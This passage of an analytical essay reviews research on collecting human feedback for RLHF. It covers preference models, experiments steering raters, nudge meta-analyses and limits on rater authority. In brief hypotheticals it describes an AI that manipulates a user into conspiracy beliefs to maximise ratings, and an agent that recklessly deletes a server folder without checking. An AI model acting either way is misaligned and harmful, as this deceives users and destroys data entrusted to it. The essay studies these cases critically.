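Regret and change in expected return differ only when chance is involved, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a second wording experiment, with ten people per group, on a map with random tunnels like those described earlier. Entering a tunnel carries no extra penalty. It is a good gamble when the van is far from the destination but a bad one when the van is close, because it will then probably come out further away.

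The control group and the regret group got the same questions as before. The third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this wording would make people consider both the reward collected so far and the van's new position, and so answer based on change in expected return.

| Question | Target | Agreement with target, control group | Agreement with target, steered group | p-value for the loss |
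|---|---|---|---|---|
| "...reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | 0.41 |
| "...prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.88 |

Neither intended shift was significant, and agreement with regret actually fell. The failure isn't surprising, since people still give credit for luck even when explicitly asked to rate the quality of a decision. The experiment also had little chance of distinguishing the two models. They can disagree only about clips in which a van enters a tunnel, and nearly all the clips came from random moves, so many pairs probably contained no tunnel.

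The rewards learned from these answers gave mixed results. For a learner that assumed people judge by change in expected return, answers to the "start with" question led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers did. For a learner that assumed people judge by regret, answers to the question about decision-making helped only when the dataset was large. With smaller datasets, they were no better than the control group's answers, or worse.

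The only significant result was unintended. Answers to the "start with" question fitted the *regret* model better than the control group's answers did (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). The researchers take this as a sign that wording can move people towards regret, although the wording they designed for that purpose had no significant effect.

This result may come from how the test was run. A Wilcoxon test ignores any pair that the model fits equally well in both groups, which should include every pair on which the two groups gave the same answer. For this question's intended effect, the published statistic of 3,452.5 and its p-value imply that about 118 pairs counted. By the same calculation, the accidental effect's statistic of 26,671 requires at least 327 pairs, so the test seems to have included many pairs on which the groups agreed.

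This could happen if the researchers rescaled the rewards separately for each group. The model would then be slightly more confident about one group's answers than the other's, even where the answers were identical. Because the model predicts most answers correctly, slightly more confidence improves the fit on most pairs, so the test could find a significant difference even if hardly anyone had answered differently. The researchers don't report how often this group agreed with the noiseless regret model, which would have shown whether this happened.

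### A video of the car

People who compare clips also have beliefs about what the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether changing those beliefs changes the answers, as their belief-based model predicts. They chose driving because most people already understand its rules and risks, and made the clips in CARLA, a driving simulator.

They recruited 259 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group watched neither video.

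Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road or stayed behind. The overtaking succeeded, so someone who judged only what happened in the clips would have little reason to object to it, but someone who doubted the car might worry that it would swerve the next time it tried.

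The researchers told people that their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car. They wanted everyone, including the control group, to answer as if teaching the car, not grading the clips. This makes sense for testing the theory, but it may have led people to think about the car's abilities more than they would in an ordinary comparison task.

The researchers excluded people who failed two attention checks, which left 146. They then removed eight at random to make the groups equal, with 46 people in each. They averaged each person's answers, so the tests compare people and avoid the main weakness of the wording experiments.

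| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unsafe video and safe video | 0.015 |
| Unsafe video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video and no video | 0.847 |

These values are corrected for the three comparisons. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did. Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups differ, was 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group and ignore ties, the one who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers about 65% of the time.

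Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that the choice of video matters, but it does not show that either video changed the answers people would have given without it, which is what a designer would usually want to know. The crashes may well explain most of the difference between the two video groups, since the group that saw them came closer to differing significantly from the control group, but 46 people per group are too few to be sure.

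### Only the most confident answers

To reduce noise, the researchers counted only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. This filter could have created some of the difference, because a video can change people's confidence without changing which clip they choose.

Suppose a person picks the cautious clip in 10 of the 15 pairs and the fast clip in the other 5, whichever video they see. After the video of good driving, they are extremely confident about 5 of the cautious choices and 3 of the fast ones, so 63% of the answers that count are cautious. After the video of crashes, they are extremely confident about 8 cautious choices and 1 fast one, so the figure is 89% even though their choices are the same. An analysis of all 15 answers would show whether this happened, but Dandekar and colleagues don't report one.

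It is also unclear what the videos changed. As a check, the researchers asked both groups that had seen a video which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4, a language model, rate each reply from 1 to 10. The ratings were lower after the crashes. But anyone who has just watched a car crash will write that it needs to learn to avoid crashing, so this mainly confirms that people had watched the video. The crashes could also have made people think about accidents in general, and they might then have preferred cautious driving from any car, including one they trusted. A fourth group that watched a different car crashing would help to separate this effect from a change in what people believed about the first car's skills.

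Even if the videos changed people's beliefs about the car, they may not have made those beliefs more accurate. Both groups judged the same clips of what they took to be the same car, and the two videos gave opposite impressions of it, so at least one video was misleading.

### What to tell people about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues suggest either telling people about the agent's known limitations or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. People could be told about gaps in its training data, an unusually wide turning circle, or what it is expected to do well and badly. Dandekar and colleagues warn that such information helps only if people can understand it, which may take technical knowledge. Regularly showing people the agent's latest behaviour might also let them see how their answers affect it.

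Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither. People might ignore a written fact about a turning circle because it is much less dramatic than a crash. But it is also more specific, which could help. Someone who reads that the car turns badly can prefer caution on bends and speed on straight roads, whereas someone who has watched it crash may prefer caution everywhere.

A single video also doesn't show how often the agent fails. On the cliff road described earlier, the longer route became the better choice once the car fell on more than about 4% of its trips. A person who has watched one fall can't tell whether the rate is 1% or 50%. Giving the failure rate as a number, or showing a random sample of drives, would be more useful than showing the best or worst drive.

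### How large are these effects?

The two studies measured different things, but we can roughly compare their results by converting both to $d$, the number of standard deviations between two groups. To convert percentages, we use the usual method of multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.55. To convert Cliff's delta, we assume that people's average answers follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Approximate $d$ |
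|---|---|
| Question about immediate outcomes | 0.24 |
| Question about decision-making, no chance | −0.03 |
| Question about decision-making, tunnels | −0.11 |
| "Start with" question, tunnels | 0.04 |
| Lesson on partial return, same game | 0.54 |
| Unsafe video compared with safe video | 0.56 |

A negative number means people moved away from the target. The last row compares two opposite videos, so showing one video rather than none presumably has a smaller effect.

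In the lung cancer experiment described at the start, presenting the same figures as deaths instead of survivors had an effect of about 0.54 on this scale. Changing the wording of the delivery questions had much less effect, even though the different versions asked for different things and should have produced different answers. Perhaps people can't tell clearly enough from phrases like "better decision-making" what they should do differently. Many people who are asked which path they prefer probably think they are already choosing the one that reflects better decision-making.

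Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, citing work by D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, argue that collecting feedback for RLHF is a kind of survey design. On this view, an answer depends partly on the question and doesn't simply reveal a preference the person already had. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what "prefer" means. A more specific question might be worth asking even if it doesn't change the average answer, because it could lead people to interpret the task in the same way. Neither wording experiment measured whether it does.

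### The dispute over nudges

Research on nudges is much larger and shows how misleading early results can be. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average $d$ of 0.43. They noticed signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish studies that worked, but judged it to be moderate.

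Maier, Bartoš and colleagues considered the bias severe and reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their method combines many statistical models of how the bias might work and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
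|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure of the options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

They conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work, which is a little stronger than their own figures support. In their first analysis, the evidence for and against an average effect was almost evenly balanced, and in the second it favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence that information nudges have no average effect was much clearer, at more than ten to one in both analyses. Corrections like these also depend on assumptions about the extent of the bias, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* cautions that a wrong assumption leads to a wrong estimate.

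A comparison that needs no correction also suggests that nudges work on average, but with about a sixth of the effect reported in academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two "nudge units", teams that test nudges at scale. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and small studies.

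Small studies exaggerate effects because only large differences can reach significance in them. With nine people per group, analysed by person, two groups have to differ by about one standard deviation to reach significance. With 46 per group and three comparisons, as in the driving study, they have to differ by about half a standard deviation. The study's estimate of 0.56 is only just above that threshold. If the true effect were 0.3, a study of this size would usually find no significant difference, and any it did find would be an overestimate. Selective publication is less of a worry for the wording experiments, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report their failures as well as their successes.

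The average effect of nudges may not be very informative. The statistics blog Data Colada uses the analysis by Mertens and colleagues as a typical example of what it considers wrong with averaging such different studies. Maier and colleagues also found large variation between studies, so some nudges might work well even if the average one doesn't, but nobody seems able to predict which. In *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?*, Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues (2024) studied nudges in digital interfaces, which are closer to a feedback screen than most nudges are. They too found a corrected average indistinguishable from zero and a lot of variation, little of which was explained by the type of nudge or by personalisation. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a larger synthesis of 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies that reached a similar result.

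Most of these studies tried to change behaviour such as eating or saving, where habits and money are involved. A person comparing two clips has nothing to lose by answering differently. Rewording the question also changes what a sensible person should answer, so it isn't a pure nudge. For both reasons, a well-chosen question could do better than the average nudge. The driving video looks more like a nudge that provides information. Nudges of that type have a poor record, which is a reason to want a replication before relying on the video.

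A designer can test a wording in a toy world, where the rewards are known, before using it on a real task. The test doesn't have to be very large. Suppose a new question raises agreement from 54.8% to 65.2%, each person judges 50 pairs, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. About 24 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

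## Do these methods change how a preference is expressed, or the preference itself?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people turn their reward function into an answer, but not the reward function itself. Steering evaluators would then be like asking people to report a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. But if the methods do change the reward function, the learner may end up with values that the designer introduced.

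### What the laboratory can show

The delivery experiments give the claim some support because everyone learned the same price list while the lesson varied. The researchers could then see how well each rule linked the list to people's answers. Partial return was much better at predicting the answers of people who had learned it than those of the control group. We can explain this without supposing that these people had come to care more about coins or less about sheep.

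This was an easy test, though. Few people have firm views about delivery vans, so the lesson had few existing values to change. People could also follow the partial return rule by adding up memorised numbers, whether or not they agreed with them. Someone comparing two ways for a robot to tidy a kitchen has no such numbers and must first decide how bad a chipped plate is. The experiments don't show that people can apply a rule to their own values, or that those values stay the same when they do.

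### One change, two explanations

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the person's reward function, so a designer sees only that the answers have changed. In the earlier lottery example, a ticket costs 1 and pays 10 one time in 20. Someone who judges clips by partial return might give different answers after a lesson on regret. They may have learned the new rule, or they may have kept the old one but stopped caring about the winnings and come to dislike gambling slightly, so that buying any ticket now feels like a loss of 0.5.

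| | No ticket | Losing ticket | Winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Afterwards, if the rule changed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Afterwards, if the values changed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rows are identical, so no number of comparisons between these clips could tell the two cases apart. More generally, anyone who judges by regret would give the same answers to every pair as a person who judges by partial return and whose reward for each action equals the optimal advantage. So whenever a lesson seems to move people from partial return to regret, a change in their values would explain their answers equally well.

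*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an even broader result by Armstrong and Mindermann. We can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by looking at behaviour alone. Even if we favour simpler explanations, we can't rule out that people act to satisfy their preferences as *little* as possible.

The difference matters once circumstances change. If the chance of winning rises to one in five, a ticket is worth 1 on average, so someone who wants money should buy it and someone who dislikes gambling still shouldn't. An agent trained to assume that the first person dislikes gambling would turn down a good bet.

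Common sense can often help us tell which has changed. For example, it would be very odd if a short lesson about scores made people indifferent to money. Common sense is less helpful with the driving videos described earlier, which could plausibly have changed either what people expected of the car or how much they cared about safety.

### Was there a preference to express?

All this assumes that people have a reward function before anyone asks them a question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who edited *The Construction of Preference* (2006), argue instead that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. One sign of this is that people will choose A over B and then give B the higher rating on a numerical scale.

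*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF. The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. When the researchers considered two requests equivalent, their ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

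The researchers also classified 44 cases in which the same person had given identical replies very different ratings. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. We can't infer from these figures how common either problem is, because the researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency. They also classified the cases partly by content, reasoning that people are unlikely to have much of a preference about a greeting.

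Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could reply that this research mostly concerns vague or unfamiliar questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. For example, nearly everyone would rather the van didn't hit the sheep, however the question is worded. It is much less clear whether people know in advance how many minutes of a robot's time a chipped plate is worth.

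Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something in between. They think people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. Someone may care about both plates and time for years without deciding how to trade one off against the other. But a reward function contains that trade-off, since it gives each thing a number. A lesson could change a person's reward function without changing their values, because the person had never settled on the numbers.

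Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this distinction differently in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that includes anything affecting how they evaluate what happens, such as beliefs and emotions. By that definition, any lesson that changes someone's evaluations also changes their reward function. So part of the disagreement is about what to call a reward function.

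If people construct their preferences when asked, no way of asking is neutral. Even "Which path do you prefer?" prompts people to consider some things and overlook others. Steering also can't distort a preference that didn't exist beforehand. This is a fair defence of steering, but a designer who relies on it can't also claim that the system learned what people already wanted.

### Feedback as a survey

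D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation. It is survey research because companies question a sample of people and combine their answers, and content moderation because the answers determine what a system may do. The researchers focus on how companies select and instruct raters, since both decisions carry judgements about what counts as good behaviour. (Booth is also a co-author of the work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.)

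One of their criticisms is that current methods have poor *construct validity*, meaning that a question may not measure what it is supposed to. Survey researchers often deal with this by defining their terms. For example, a survey might count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. This definition changes some people's answers without changing whether anyone has a job. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly hope to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

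The comparison works well for partial return, because "Which path has the highest score so far?" has a correct answer once the person knows the rewards. It works less well for "Which path reflects better decision-making?", because the wording may affect what people think good decision-making is. Survey researchers normally call a question *leading* if its wording pushes people towards an answer, and they try to reword it. Steering pushes people on purpose, so the designer should at least report the wording and instructions along with the results.

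### A rule people half reject

After the lesson experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reminded people of the rule they had learned and asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

| Game and rule | Average rating | How often people followed the rule | How often the control group's answers matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, partial return | 4.2 | 75.5% | 53.7% |
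| Delivery, regret | 6.3 | 75.4% | 68.8% |
| Space, partial return | 4.8 | 86.3% | 60.0% |
| Space, regret | 6.6 | 72.6% | 72.9% |

People found regret more convincing. Each group had only ten people, but a t-test on the published averages and variances gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the gap in the delivery game. The researchers report p < 0.05 for the gap in the space game.

Yet people followed partial return at least as often as regret. This is probably the best evidence that the lesson changed how people answered and not what they thought. If it had persuaded them that only the score so far matters, they should have agreed with the rule most of the time. Instead, they followed it in three-quarters of their answers but said they agreed with it only about half the time, which is roughly how often the control group chose the same way without any lesson. (A rating isn't a percentage, so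 the match is only suggestive.)

The regret ratings are harder to interpret. People may have agreed with the rule either because it described how they already judged or because the lesson convinced them. The researchers asked only after the lesson, so we can't tell which.

People can apply the rule correctly without believing in it. An accountant can report this quarter's profit accurately while thinking that the company will fail. In the same way, a person can report that the van with the coins has the higher score while thinking that the other van drove better. If the learner treats the answer as information about the score, it can recover the rewards and use them to calculate that making progress is better. The person might then be happy with the resulting behaviour, despite disagreeing with the rule.

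Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers phrased the lesson. They told people that the *better* path is always the one with the higher score so far. This is false in a game where the aim is to maximise the final profit, so people were right to doubt it. The researchers could have said they only wanted to know which path had the higher score, whether or not it was better.

People who dislike a rule or only half believe it may go back to their own judgement when nobody is checking, and a learner that assumes partial return would then misread their answers. The datasets published by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could show whether this happened. Wrong answers should favour the better-driven van about half the time if people were making arithmetic mistakes, and much more often if they were using their own judgement.

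### Were people just obeying?

A *demand effect* occurs when participants work out what an experiment is about and behave accordingly. In the lesson experiments, people hardly had to guess, because the researchers stated the rule, corrected people who broke it during practice, and then asked a question that named the score. Most people who are asked which path has the highest score so far will try to answer that question, whichever path they prefer.

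A company collecting feedback mostly wants people to follow its instructions. It pays them to answer in a particular way, and they don't need to agree with the rule as long as they apply it to what they really value. Demand effects are a bigger problem for the claim that these methods influence *preferences*. The control group said which path it preferred, while the other groups reported the result of a calculation, so the experiment may show only that people can follow instructions.

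It is harder to tell with the other methods. Nobody told people to use the scores on the screen, but a person who sees an "opportunity cost" under each clip may reasonably conclude that the researchers want them to consider it. Changing only the wording of the question gives a weaker hint and had a weaker effect.

Demand effects could also have distorted the agreement ratings. It is awkward to tell researchers that their rule is wrong, so true agreement with partial return may be even lower than 4.2. But people who had learned regret faced the same awkwardness, so politeness alone doesn't explain why they agreed so much more.

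### Who may choose the rule?

Some of the differences between preference models are moral. Suppose two drivers take the same risk by running a red light, and only one hits a pedestrian. Their decisions are equally bad when judged by regret, but the unlucky driver's is much worse when judged by change in expected return. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades under the name of *moral luck*, and a company that teaches its evaluators to use regret has taken a side in that debate.

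Whether a designer is entitled to do that depends on why the company is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible reasons. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn, for example, whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, they represent the public and have some right to decide.

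Extension gives the designer the most freedom. OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early language model, to their own preferences. Coyne reports that they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Teaching such raters a rule is fine, because nobody claims that their answers are independent.

If people's answers are supposed to be evidence, teaching them a clearer way to report what they know seems fine, but teaching them what to report would defeat the purpose. Practising in a toy world helps because the designer can correct how people use the rule without telling them how to value anything in the real task.

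Steering is hardest to justify when raters are supposed to have authority. Coyne argues that selecting people for their agreement with the designers, or calibrating them with worked examples, undermines the independence that gives their decisions weight. The lesson on preference models relied heavily on such examples. A company could teach its raters this way and then tell the public that ordinary people had decided how its system behaves. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", because the designers appear to have handed over responsibility that they kept.

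He also points out that people infer their role from the question itself. They may take "Which path do you prefer?" as an invitation to decide, whereas "Which path has the highest score so far?" is a question of fact. A designer who changes the wording to make answers easier to model may also be taking a decision away from people without telling them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a negotiation can endorse bad values if the participants hold them, and proposes a minimum standard that no agreement could override. Whether coins should count separately from progress is too minor a question to negotiate, but it seems worth asking the public whether to excuse a self-driving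 car's reckless decision that happened to end well.

### When does steering become manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues mostly worry about AI systems that influence their users, but their examples also apply to designers. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first and rates it −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist he rates it 100 each time. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings over more than two steps will therefore convert him. Going by his original preferences would prevent this, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would keep him one.

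A designer who judges lessons by how predictable they make people has a similar incentive. In a real task, the designer doesn't know the true rewards and can only check how well a *learned* reward function predicts new answers. Those predictions would improve if a lesson taught people to use the rule more consistently, but they would also improve if a lesson led people to ignore everything in the kitchen except chipped plates. The second lesson might well score better, even though it would make their feedback far worse.

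Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and find that every one either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. They also show that changing the story in an example like Bob's, but not the mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. One reason, given in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), is that preferences record only the result of someone's reasoning, so a model of preferences can't easily tell progress from arbitrary change. A person who starts favouring the van that makes progress would click the same way whether they had noticed something they used to miss or were just copying the examples.

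One reasonable test is whether the person would approve of the influence both before and after it. Based on the ratings, most people would probably approve of the regret lesson afterwards, and fewer would approve of the partial return lesson, but nobody asked them beforehand. Openness also matters. Lessons are the strongest of the practical methods but also the most open, because people know the rule and can disagree with it. A reworded question or a carefully chosen video may have less effect, but people can't object to its influence if they don't notice it.

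### How to tell the two apart

No experiment can completely avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because every test has to assume something about how people turn values into behaviour. But several tests would make one explanation much more plausible than the other.

The simplest test is to let people do the task themselves. After a lesson on partial return, researchers could have people drive and pay them according to the final score. In a task with no stated rewards, they could let people steer a robot in their own kitchen. If the lesson changed only how people answer, they should still head for the destination, but if it made them care only about the next few coins, their driving should get worse. Ghafouri and colleagues list the ability to predict actual choices as one sign of a genuine preference. Their other signs include giving the same answer over time and under different wordings,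 but someone who had only memorised a rule would pass those tests too.

Researchers could also teach the same people both rules and ask them to switch between them. If one reward function explains both sets of answers, the person has probably kept the same values and changed only the rule. If each set needs its own reward function, something other than the rule has changed. Researchers should vary the order in which people learn the rules, so that the effects of practice with one rule aren't mistaken for a change in values.

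In cases like the lottery ticket, changing the task would help show whether people have learned to judge decisions or have come to dislike gambling. If the odds improve, only people who have learned to judge decisions should start to favour buying.

Comparing clips that start in different cells can also show that a person isn't judging by regret. Someone who judges by regret would rate the best clips from any two cells equally, whatever they value. So if every clip that starts in one cell loses to every clip that starts in another, the person can't be judging by regret, and no change in values would explain the answers. The lesson experiments couldn't use this test because both clips in each pair started in the same cell.

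To test for lasting effects, researchers would need a task people already have views on, such as how a car should drive them to work. They could ask an ordinary question before the lesson, right after it and a month later, without mentioning the rule. A control group would have to answer the same number of questions, because judging hundreds of examples might by itself change people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts people's preferences.

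Demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want, need a separate check. Researchers could tell half the participants that they expect the lesson to change which path people *prefer*, and tell the other half that they expect it not to. If the two halves then answer the ordinary question differently, some of the apparent change in preference comes from a wish to be helpful.

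## Does this carry over to language models and robots?

When a person compares two chatbot replies, partial return and regret usually make the same prediction. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action, so both segments start in the same state. If nothing of value follows either reply, all four models favour the better reply by the same margin, as in the case described earlier.

In single-step training, luck does not matter because the reward is assumed to depend only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the user does next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that such training mostly removes the differences between the preference models, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks.

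### One program, two interpretations

Knox and colleagues show that the usual way of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either preference model. Developers collect comparisons of single replies, fit a score $g(s,a)$ for reply $a$ to prompt $s$, and train the language model to write replies with high scores.

If people judge by partial return, $g$ is a reward. The best reply is then the one with the highest

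$$Q^*(s,a) = g(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the conversation after the user has responded. The usual method ignores everything after the reply, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. That leaves $Q^* = g$, so the best reply is the one with the highest $g$.

If people judge by regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage. The best reply has the highest advantage whatever the discount factor, so it is again the one with the highest $g$, and the same program works for both models.

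Knox and colleagues prefer the regret interpretation because it doesn't require a discount factor of zero, which ignores rewards from later turns. Rewards in a chatbot conversation should add up over its turns, and developers haven't justified ignoring the later ones. People's answers about single replies can't justify it, because under partial return they would be the same for any discount factor.

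Knox and colleagues treat a language model's whole reply as one action, because the person doesn't respond while the model is writing it. Developers often train the model to write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no reward until the last token, which can make a single reply look like a long task. Knox and colleagues instead treat the writing as a search for a good action. Developers also usually penalise the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. This doesn't affect the argument, because $g$ and the penalty are the same under both interpretations.

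### A question in the middle of a conversation

The derivation shows that one program suits both models, but people following different models can still give it different answers. Suppose a user asks for a running plan. One reply is a generic plan worth 3, which ends the conversation. The other is a question about injuries, which is worth nothing in itself but leads to a tailored plan worth 5.

Under partial return, the generic plan scores 3 higher than the question, and the logistic rule predicts that 95 people in 100 will choose it. Under regret, the question scores 2 higher, and the rule predicts that 88 in 100 will choose it. The program trains the chatbot to do whatever people preferred, so it learns to ask about injuries only if people look ahead. The choice between partial return and regret can therefore matter even when people compare single replies, as long as the conversation could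 continue.

A designer could try to fix this by asking people to judge by partial return and then training the chatbot on the total score over a conversation. The problem with added constants would then come back. If every reply scored a little too high, the chatbot would get a higher total by keeping people talking.

People could compare whole conversations instead, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers don't yet widely use multi-turn interactions in training.

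### A reckless success and a careful failure

The models can differ much more for an agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands or using other software. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent could delete an old folder without checking its contents, or check them and make a backup first.

Finishing the job is worth 3, a harmless failure 0, and losing customers' data −30. Deleting without checking finishes the job nine times in ten and loses data the other time, so it is worth −0.3 on average. The careful method also finishes the job nine times in ten, but the other time the agent loses its connection and stops without doing harm, so it is worth 2.7 on average. Now suppose a person compares a reckless run that happened to succeed with a careful run that happened to fail.

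| | Reckless success | Careful failure | Predicted share choosing the reckless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Change in expected return | 0.3 | −2.7 | 95% |
| Regret | 3 | 0 | 5% |

Bootstrapped return agrees with partial return because both runs are over. Only regret favours the careful agent.

More comparisons don't necessarily fix this. Suppose a person compares 100 random pairs, each with one reckless and one careful run, and judges them by outcome without noise. On average, 81 pairs are ties because both runs succeed, and the person prefers the reckless run in 9 pairs and the careful run in 10. A learner that treats these answers as judgements of the agent's decisions will rate the two methods almost equally. A learner that assumes partial return can do better if it learns how bad losing data is, because it can then weight that loss by its probability.

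Regret gives the right answer only if the person judges by what the agent knew. Whether anyone needed the folder was already settled when the agent deleted it, so someone who knows that nobody needed it may reason that deleting it was certain to work. The reckless run then has a regret of 0 and the careful run a regret of 0.3, so the person again rates the reckless run higher.

One remedy is to stop the recording after the agent commits to an action but before the result appears. The reckless run then changes expected return by −3 and the careful run by 0, so the change in expected return matches regret. Partial return is zero for both. People would still need a rough idea of the odds, but they couldn't reward the agent for being lucky.

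### How researchers compare agents' runs

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests whether people who compare whole runs of language-model agents follow any of these preference models. Researchers do compare such runs, but they often use software or another language model to judge them, and their rules for judging treat luck very differently.

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) ranks runs by a computed rule: a success beats a failure, and if both runs succeed, the one with fewer steps wins. In the server example, the reckless agent loses data on one job in ten, but deleting without checking takes fewer steps. It would therefore win about 90 pairs in 100 and lose 9, scoring 0.81 on the measure's scale from −1 to 1.

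*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, compares only successful runs to judge which was cleaner. Success therefore can't decide the comparison, but every careful failure is excluded. The benchmark's designers seem to have encountered lucky successes too. They withdrew runs from one model that had passed the automatic check but behaved unreliably, and they now spot-check new runs from models with low success rates.

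Judging each criterion separately looks more promising. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, has a language model compare two runs on one dimension at a time, such as tool use or the quality of the end result. A judge could then rate the reckless run low on method and high on outcome.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three language-model judges score each run under a written rubric, and two people independently choose the better run in a sample of pairs. The rubrics are a form of steering, but the human check measures agreement, not which preference model people follow. The researchers also discard runs that remain ambiguous after a further review. These may well include runs where a good method led to a bad result, which would be the most useful for telling the preference models apart.

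Judgements of single steps offer weak evidence that people consider where a step is leading. In *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025), 20 researchers each judged 50 steps by choosing among alternatives, and their choices matched an automatic verifier's 82% of the time. If most of the reward comes from finishing the task, intermediate steps have nearly equal partial return, so people judging by partial return would have had little basis for choosing. However, the researchers may simply have valued tidy steps for their own sake.

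### How much freedom do labellers have?

For ordinary chatbot replies, the research on labellers mostly concerns which values they apply, not how they treat future rewards. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measure how much room labellers have to decide what "better" means. They had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. The replies came from two public datasets of human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

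The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In some of the rest, no principle favoured either reply. In the others, at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, which the researchers call consensus. In these consensus pairs, people still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Nobody had given the labellers these principles, and a "consensus" can rest on a single principle if the other 20 give no reason to prefer either reply. GPT-4o may also have misread some replies. The figures show that people's choices often departed from one plausible list of values, but not that people ignored instructions.

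The PKU data do hint at how the question affects people's answers. Besides giving an overall preference, labellers said which reply was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues inferred from each set of answers how people ranked the principles when they conflicted. The ranking from the helpfulness answers reversed the order of 25.6% of pairs of principles relative to the ranking from overall preferences, and the ranking from the safety answers reversed 32.1%. Naming a criterion changes the answers, as it should, but this wasn't an experiment on preference models.

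Changing labellers' answers may also not be enough to change the final system. Reward models trained on the Anthropic data ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from people. Two language models then trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of pairs differently from people, slightly more than the 69% and 39% before training. Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking the language models to choose between replies, so what the models write might have improved more than their choices did.

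### Judging after the consequences

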